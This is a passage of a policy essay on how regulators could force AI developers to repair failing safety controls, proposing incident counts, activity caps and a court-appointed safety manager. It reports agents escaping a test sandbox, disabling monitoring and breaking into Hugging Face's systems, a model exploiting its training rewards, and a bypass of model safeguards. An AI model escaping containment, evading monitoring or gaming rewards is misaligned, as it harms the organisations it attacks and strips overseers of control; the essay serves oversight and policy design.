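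OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. The state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings secured similar promises, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

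Delaware's attorney general can also ask the state's Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, and the court can then appoint a receiver to wind the corporation up. But closing OpenAI would be so drastic that a threat to do so over a faulty test environment would hardly be believable.

The Safety and Security Committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. But the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to oversee the company, and the committee's members are all part-time. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

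The memorandum also required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Missing it would be a clear breach, but the memorandum sets no automatic consequence.

Another weakness is that the strongest measure listed in the memorandum is halting a release. The committee also oversees development and has a right to approve the company's safety actions, so it may be able to stop a dangerous test. Stating that power explicitly would have been useful, because the model behind most of the July attack was never going to be released.

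### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The states may act sooner. A group of 15 has demanded answers about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

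The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it usually negotiates an order, which typically lasts 20 years. In privacy and security cases, the order often requires an outside assessor to check the company's controls every two years. A company that breaks the order becomes liable for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so the FTC can usually fine a company only after a second offence.

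Facebook's case shows both the strengths and the weaknesses of this approach. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to have its privacy controls assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook paid, found that the controls were working effectively between 2015 and 2017, although Facebook had learned in that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data. In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, under which the FTC had to approve the assessor and the assessor could not rely mainly on what managers said.

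In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the second order too. The agency proposed to stop Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy programme fully complied. Meta challenged the proposal in court.

That proposal combined a cap on activity with a test for lifting the cap, and the FTC could try the same design on an AI developer that broke an order. But the proposal came 11 years after the first order. AI developers now release new generations of models within weeks of each other, so a process this slow would mostly deal with controls on models that nobody uses any more.

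The FTC can also ask a federal court to appoint a receiver. It usually does so to take control of a fraudulent business before the money disappears, so those cases provide little guidance on repairing an AI developer's controls.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, specifically regulates frontier developers. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

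The law defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The attack could still count if a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to Bonta may meet neither definition, so a regulator who received only reportable incidents could miss a pattern of smaller failures.

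SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has done so. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Compared with its older Preparedness Framework, the new document makes outside evaluation optional and applies largely to models used outside the company. SB 53 requires frameworks to address risks from internal use but leaves much of their content to the developer.

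The Unfair Competition Law makes it harder for developers to abandon their earlier promises. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to implement the robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If a court agrees that this misled the public, a voluntary promise will have become enforceable. Other developers might respond by keeping their promises more carefully or by making fewer of them.

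New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Raising penalties for repeat violations is a good principle, but the amounts are small. If a repair would delay a model by two months and cost the developer $500 million in sales, the state would have to prove more than 160 repeat violations before the penalties exceeded the lost sales.

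### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act provides the strongest explicit powers over the models themselves. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough or if it suspects serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then ask the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion,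 the maximum is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

When the Commission sets a fine, it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. A company that leaves a control broken for a year should therefore get a larger fine than one that fixes it in a week. But there is no separate, harsher measure for a company that repairs a control and then lets it fail again.

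The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers of the most capable models must manage serious risks that arise during development, but only for models they bring to market. The Commission probably has no power over a research model that never leaves the company. European officials could therefore recall a product used by millions of people but might be unable to stop a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

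### Proposals for stronger powers

OpenAI can currently decide for itself when to stop and restart training its most capable models. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in this training on 25 September 2026 and ended it on 1 October. It did not have to satisfy any outside body before resuming.

Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

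The power to block training would fill the largest gap in present law, because it would apply before a model is released. It differs from a rule about persistent failure, because a company with excellent controls might propose a training run that is too dangerous, and a company whose controls have often failed might propose a fairly safe one. The government would need to assess both the danger of the proposed run and the company's record of control failures.

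*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit. If the new duties cost $100 million a year, they would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it had $50 billion in sales, but 10% if it had $1 billion. A compulsory wait could also protect whichever company is ahead.

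A law can reduce the first problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does with its main duties. The power to block training would also mainly affect the companies with the most ambitious training runs, including Anthropic, so a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to support it. The more lasting risk comes from who writes the tests and staffs the agency, because much of the relevant expertise is inside a few companies, and officials who expect to work for one of them later may hesitate to block its next model.

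### Which measures exist

The table lists the measures in rough order of severity.

| Measure | Who can impose it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | California and the EU; New York from January 2027 | Reports of smaller failures that form a pattern |
| Investigation | State attorneys general, the FTC and the European Commission | Routine inspection, like that of nuclear plants |
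| Monitor or assessor | A court or the FTC, usually through a settlement | A power to send one in without a lawsuit or the company's agreement |
| Fine | Courts and the European Commission | In US law, amounts that rise steeply when a failure recurs |
| Order to repair controls | A court, the FTC or the European Commission | A fixed remediation window |
| Activity cap | The European Commission, for models on the market; possibly a US court or the FTC | A clear power over internal training and testing |
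| Takeover | Possibly a California court, under section 17203 | A stated trigger, a clear precedent and an exit test |
| Closure | Delaware's Court of Chancery, by revoking a charter | A plan for who would then control the models |

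## A trigger for AI developers, worked through

A legislature could write the missing trigger, repair deadline and exit test into one statute. The easiest way to find such a statute's weak points is to draft one with actual numbers and test it.

### Proposals already published

The published proposal closest to a receivership is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*. It would create a federal agency that could seize a failing AI company, remove its managers and keep its services running. The agency could also forbid the company from deleting its models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. But the trigger is insolvency, so the agency could not seize a profitable developer that kept losing control of its agents. The takeover would also be permanent, because the company would become a public research institute.

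The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, uses an incident as its trigger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to stop running a model, cut off access, suspend one kind of use or shut a system down. Such an order would stop a dangerous system but would not repair the company that built it. Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks on AI. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system or service, and none fully explained when it may resume.

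*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress require every frontier developer to join an industry body supervised by a government agency. The proposal is based on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The body could fine a developer, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar a developer from operating. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has helped develop a plan for a regulator of this kind.

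Ball (2025) proposes a milder approach in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opt in, and certification would protect those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

None of these proposals would put a temporary manager in charge of safety at a solvent developer because it keeps failing to repair its controls.

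### An illustrative scheme

The scheme in the table is an illustration, and every number in it is an assumption. The scheme would need a new statute and an agency to run it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Minor failure | A control fails, but another control prevents any effect. The developer logs it and reports it quarterly. |
| Serious incident | An agent gets outside the limits of its test or task, an agent disables monitoring, or staff run a highly capable model without monitoring. The developer reports it within 72 hours. |
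| Severe incident | An agent breaks into another organisation's systems, an agent or a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model, or an agent's unauthorised actions injure someone. The developer reports it within 24 hours. |
| Inspection | After two serious incidents in 12 months, the agency sends in inspectors whom it chooses and pays. |
| Count trigger | Three serious incidents in 12 months, or one severe incident. |
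| Missed-repair trigger | Four weeks after reporting a serious incident, the developer has not finished the repair, or the repair fails the agency's test. |
| Remediation window | Eight weeks from the agency's notice, with a check after four. The agency can extend it once, by four weeks, if it publishes its reasons. |
| Activity cap | From the day of the notice, the developer may not release a new model. It may not train or test models more capable than those it already sells, except as the repair requires. The cap ends when the repair passes the agency's test. |
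| Outside manager | If the window closes without a successful repair, the agency must ask a court to appoint a manager for safety functions. The cap stays in place. |
| Exit test | The company's own staff and systems stop 300 varied escape attempts by the most capable model it plans to run next. For a year afterwards, one more serious incident brings the manager back. |

The manager would control sandboxes, monitoring, incident response and the safety staff, and could stop any training run or test. The company would have to fund this work. Its existing executives would keep control of products, prices, customer relations and any research the cap allows. The manager could not change a model's output on politics or any other subject, except to fix a safety fault.

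The count covers the whole company, including tests it pays a supplier to run. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating a developer's activities as a whole, because some risks, such as sabotage by an insider, have little to do with the properties of any one model. A separate count for each model would also restart at zero with every release.

Incidents with the same cause count as one, since otherwise a faulty sandbox containing a thousand agents could produce a thousand incidents. But if the fault returns after the developer has declared it fixed, that counts as a new incident.

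The thresholds are low because the aim is to act while failures still do little harm. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, criticises a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Thresholds that high may make sense for banning a model, but they would be useless for counting control failures, because a company could lose control of its agents every month without reaching them.

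### What the count catches

If serious incidents arrive at random, at an average of λ a year, the chance of at least three in a year is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2). Suppose a developer with sound controls averages 0.5 incidents a year and one with poor controls averages 3.

| Incidents reported in a year | Poor developer, reports all | Poor developer, reports half | Sound developer, reports all |
|---|---|---|---|
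| At least two | 80% | 44% | 9% |
| At least three | 58% | 19% | 1.4% |

If two of ten developers have poor controls and all ten report honestly, a threshold of two incidents picks out an average of 1.6 poor developers and 0.7 sound ones a year. Nearly a third of those picked out would be sound, which is acceptable for an inspection but not for a cap that might cost $500 million. With a threshold of three incidents, the poor developers picked out outnumber the sound ones by ten to one. This higher threshold misses 42% of poor developers in any one year, but only 18% of all poor developers stay below it two years running.

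These figures assume that a developer's incident rate stays the same as it grows. If a sound developer runs twice as many agents and its rate doubles to one incident a year, its chance of reaching three rises from 1.4% to 8%. I don't think the agency should adjust the count for the number of agents. The risk to other people's computers depends on how many escapes there are, whatever the developer's size, so a developer that doubles its agents should have to improve its controls.

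### Why concealment must cost more than disclosure

The biggest problem with the scheme is underreporting. A poor developer that leaves out every second incident cuts its chance of meeting the count trigger from 58% to 19%, as the half-reporting column shows.

Suppose a developer with two incidents on record discovers a third. If it reports the incident, the cap costs it $500 million. If it conceals the incident, the agency finds out with probability *q*, and the developer then pays for the cap plus a penalty *F*. Concealment is cheaper on average when *q* × ($500 million + *F*) is less than $500 million. To deter concealment, *F* must exceed $500 million × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

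For honesty to be cheaper than concealment, the penalty must exceed $2 billion at a 20% chance of detection, $500 million at 50%, and $125 million at 80%. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, as under California's SB 53, honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were at least 99.8%. Better detection is therefore a more practical deterrent than enormous fines, which courts may hesitate to impose. The scheme itself could also supply part of the penalty by counting a concealed incident as three, so that discovering it would start the cap at once.

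Punishing concealment doesn't help when the developer doesn't know what happened, as at OpenAI in July. A penalty only for hiding known incidents would also give companies a reason to look less carefully for them. The scheme therefore treats running a highly capable model without monitoring as a serious incident in itself.

Voluntary disclosure can also come late. Perez notes that Anthropic revealed only in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. The rollback might not have been a reportable incident under the scheme, but a similar delay in disclosing reportable incidents would make a 12-month count much less useful.

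The agency therefore needs its own ways of finding incidents. Inspectors should be able to read monitoring records and internal messages and talk to any employee in private. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. One OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain, so an inspector who had interviewed staff in June might have heard about them then.

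Access alone may not be enough, because inspectors will also need time to check by hand any analysis done by AI agents. The three outsiders who investigated the July attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. The investigators' first invitation was for only two days.

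Other companies could also help by reporting failures. Hugging Face found the July intrusion in its own systems, so victims need somewhere to report. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a liability rule for frontier developers. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. This would give rivals a financial reason to report each other's failures, although they would probably exaggerate some of them.

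### Why the window lasts weeks

Crown Melbourne had two years to become fit to hold its casino licence. If an AI developer completes a new model every ten weeks, it will complete ten in that time. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at about seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. At those rates, models would become about 11 times as capable at software development in two years, and 28 times as capable at cybersecurity.

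Over eight weeks, the same rates imply growth of about 20% and 29%. That is still enough that the developer has to stop the work that creates the risk while it repairs the control. Otherwise engineers would be fixing a sandbox for today's model while their colleagues trained one that could break out of it. The cap also has to cover internal training and tests, because the July attack began in a test.

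Eight weeks is a guess based on two cases. Anthropic voluntarily delayed for at least six weeks, which suggests that a developer can do useful repairs in about that time. OpenAI's repair in early July took days and failed almost immediately.

A cap also puts more pressure on a developer than on a bank. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that leading models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, an eight-week delay could cost almost a third of that income. A developer's managers might therefore be unable to tolerate a cap for even seven months, let alone the seven years that Wells Fargo's managers lived with theirs.

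The same pressure makes a mistaken cap expensive. If each cap costs $500 million, undeserved caps would cost a sound developer an average of about $7 million a year under the count trigger, compared with $45 million if the threshold were two.

An agency also has to check that the developer obeys the cap. Perez explains that the program directing an agent and the model behind it often run on different companies' servers, so stopping one can leave the other running. Inspectors would need records from cloud providers as well as from the developer.

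### Testing the scheme on the July attack

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had unauthorised internet access. Under the scheme, this would have been the first serious incident, and OpenAI would have had to report it within three days and finish the repair by about the end of June. But agents were still misbehaving on 27 June, and an outage in early July prompted the first repair. The missed-repair trigger would therefore have stopped the tests roughly ten days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

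The count would have been too slow. It would have reached two on 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet after the repair, which would have brought in inspectors three days before the break-in. The break-in, as a severe incident, would have started the cap by itself, but only once OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, on 19 or 20 July.

This is some evidence for having both triggers, but anyone who designs a scheme after July 2026 will choose thresholds that would have caught that attack. The result also depends on OpenAI reporting the May warning, which its leaders misunderstood. The law should therefore define incidents by what happened, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, so that staff don't have to judge how serious an incident is before reporting it.

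### Who could run a developer's safety work

Very few people are qualified to run safety at a frontier developer, and most of them work for one. A manager from a rival might favour the rival, and one from the company itself might protect old colleagues.

Limiting the job to safety functions makes it easier to fill. The manager would need experience of running secure systems and responding to incidents, which people outside AI companies have, but wouldn't need to know how to train a better model. The company's own safety staff, some of whom may have been asking for the same repairs for months, would supply most of the specialist knowledge.

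Pay is another obstacle. Thomas notes that rigid government rules on hiring and salaries make it hard to attract experts, and suggests using industry fees to pay market wages. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would instead set pay at a nationalised developer at civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. In a takeover meant to last months, civil service pay would drive out the people who know how to fix the fault.

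There may also be no known fix. Greenblatt acknowledged that there are no good methods yet for overseeing large groups of agents working together. In that case a new manager would do no better than the old one, and the cap would have to protect the public until researchers found a method.

### Access to model weights

Each person with access to a model's weights gives a thief another way to steal them, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. An outside manager with a staff of ten would add little risk at a company where hundreds of people already have access, but a lot at one that has limited access to twenty people.

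The best reply is that authority over a model doesn't require possession of it. The manager can read monitoring records, order tests and stop a run while the weights stay on the company's computers. If the repair requires handling the weights, the company's engineers can do it under supervision. Some risk would remain, because the power to order a system opened can be as useful to a spy as its password. The manager's team should therefore go through the same security checks as the company's most trusted staff.

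### Political abuse

A government could use safety as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) describes how Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use the company's models for autonomous killing or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain threat", which would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others to cut business ties with it, and Anthropic sued.

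In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but, Perez notes, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Soon afterwards OpenAI limited a new model to a small set of companies at the government's request. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

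These cases are good evidence that officials may misuse power over AI companies, but they are also a reason to have published triggers. Under the illustrative scheme, a president who wanted to cap a company would need reported incidents or a failed test, and a court would choose the manager. Officials could still stretch the definition of an incident or send more inspectors to companies they disliked, so a developer should be able to appeal quickly against each finding. Unless Congress limited the older, looser powers at the same time, a new statute would leave them in place and give a hostile government an additional power to use against developers.

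### Rivals, China and customers

A capped developer loses ground to its competitors. This is partly intended, since a company that gained by neglecting its controls should lose the gain. The country loses less. Suppose the leading American developer is one month ahead of the second, and an eight-week cap stops it completely. The second catches up after a month and carries on, so the best American model arrives one month late.

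Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind the leaders, according to Schneier and Sanders, so even a month's delay matters. The harm would be much greater if one fault led the agency to cap every American developer at once. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents linked to the same outside testing firm. If a shared fault caused a serious incident, it would add only one to each company's count, but a severe incident could stop them all. The agency might then have to let developers resume as soon as they stopped using the faulty supplier, even if other repairs were unfinished. This would weaken the scheme, but a law that could halt a whole industry over one supplier's mistake would probably not last beyond its first use.

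Customers are easier to protect. When the Commerce Department issued its order in June, Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company trained a filter against the known weakness. The illustrative cap would instead leave released models running, so a hospital using one would not be affected. If the fault were in a released model, the agency could first suspend only the dangerous kind of use, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

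### Irreversible harm before a pattern appears

Any rule triggered by repeated failure requires some failures to happen first. If each serious incident has a 2% chance of turning into a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the first three will is about 6%, which is far too high for a disaster that nobody can reverse.

The scheme reduces this risk by acting on one severe incident or one missed repair, but it cannot prevent a catastrophe that comes without warning. Thomas argues that irreversible harms require tests before release and "circuit-breaker mechanisms". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. I think this objection is correct and that a persistence trigger can only supplement such measures.

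### How a limited takeover differs from nationalisation

Some people would go much further and put AI companies under public ownership. Ackerman argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and that the public cannot see what happens inside their companies. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but kept working on it. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty and says the government should take the companies without paying for them. He says it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

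Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes the plan, the government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would choose winners and protect them from newcomers. They might also pressure companies over their models' outputs. He cites the Trump administration's special stake in U.S. Steel as an example of control that spread beyond its original purpose, since the administration used it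 to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Ackerman's best point is that a handful of people are choosing a risk for everyone else. But public ownership wouldn't by itself repair a sandbox. The jails on Rikers Island, the troubled housing agencies and Slough's council were all public, and their controls failed for years. A state that owned a developer might also supervise it less strictly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that even a state that owns only part of a company may become reluctant to investigate it, and proposes that the ministry regulating the company should not hold the public stake.

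Under the illustrative scheme, the owners would keep their shares and profits. The outside manager would arrive only after a failed repair, control only safety functions and leave when the company passed a test. This avoids most of Thierer's objections, since the government would not choose products and rival companies would keep competing. He also accepts that generally applicable regulation can be a sensible response to concerns about AI. His warning about control that spreads still applies, because temporary arrangements can last. California's prison medical receivership is now in its twenty-first year. A court should therefore have to justify keeping the manager every six months.

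Ackerman could reply that a developer returned to its owners would have the same reasons to neglect its controls as before. The year of probation after exit partly answers this, because one more serious incident would bring the manager back. If a developer needed a third or fourth takeover, probation would no longer be a convincing answer, and the case for changing who owns the company would be much stronger.
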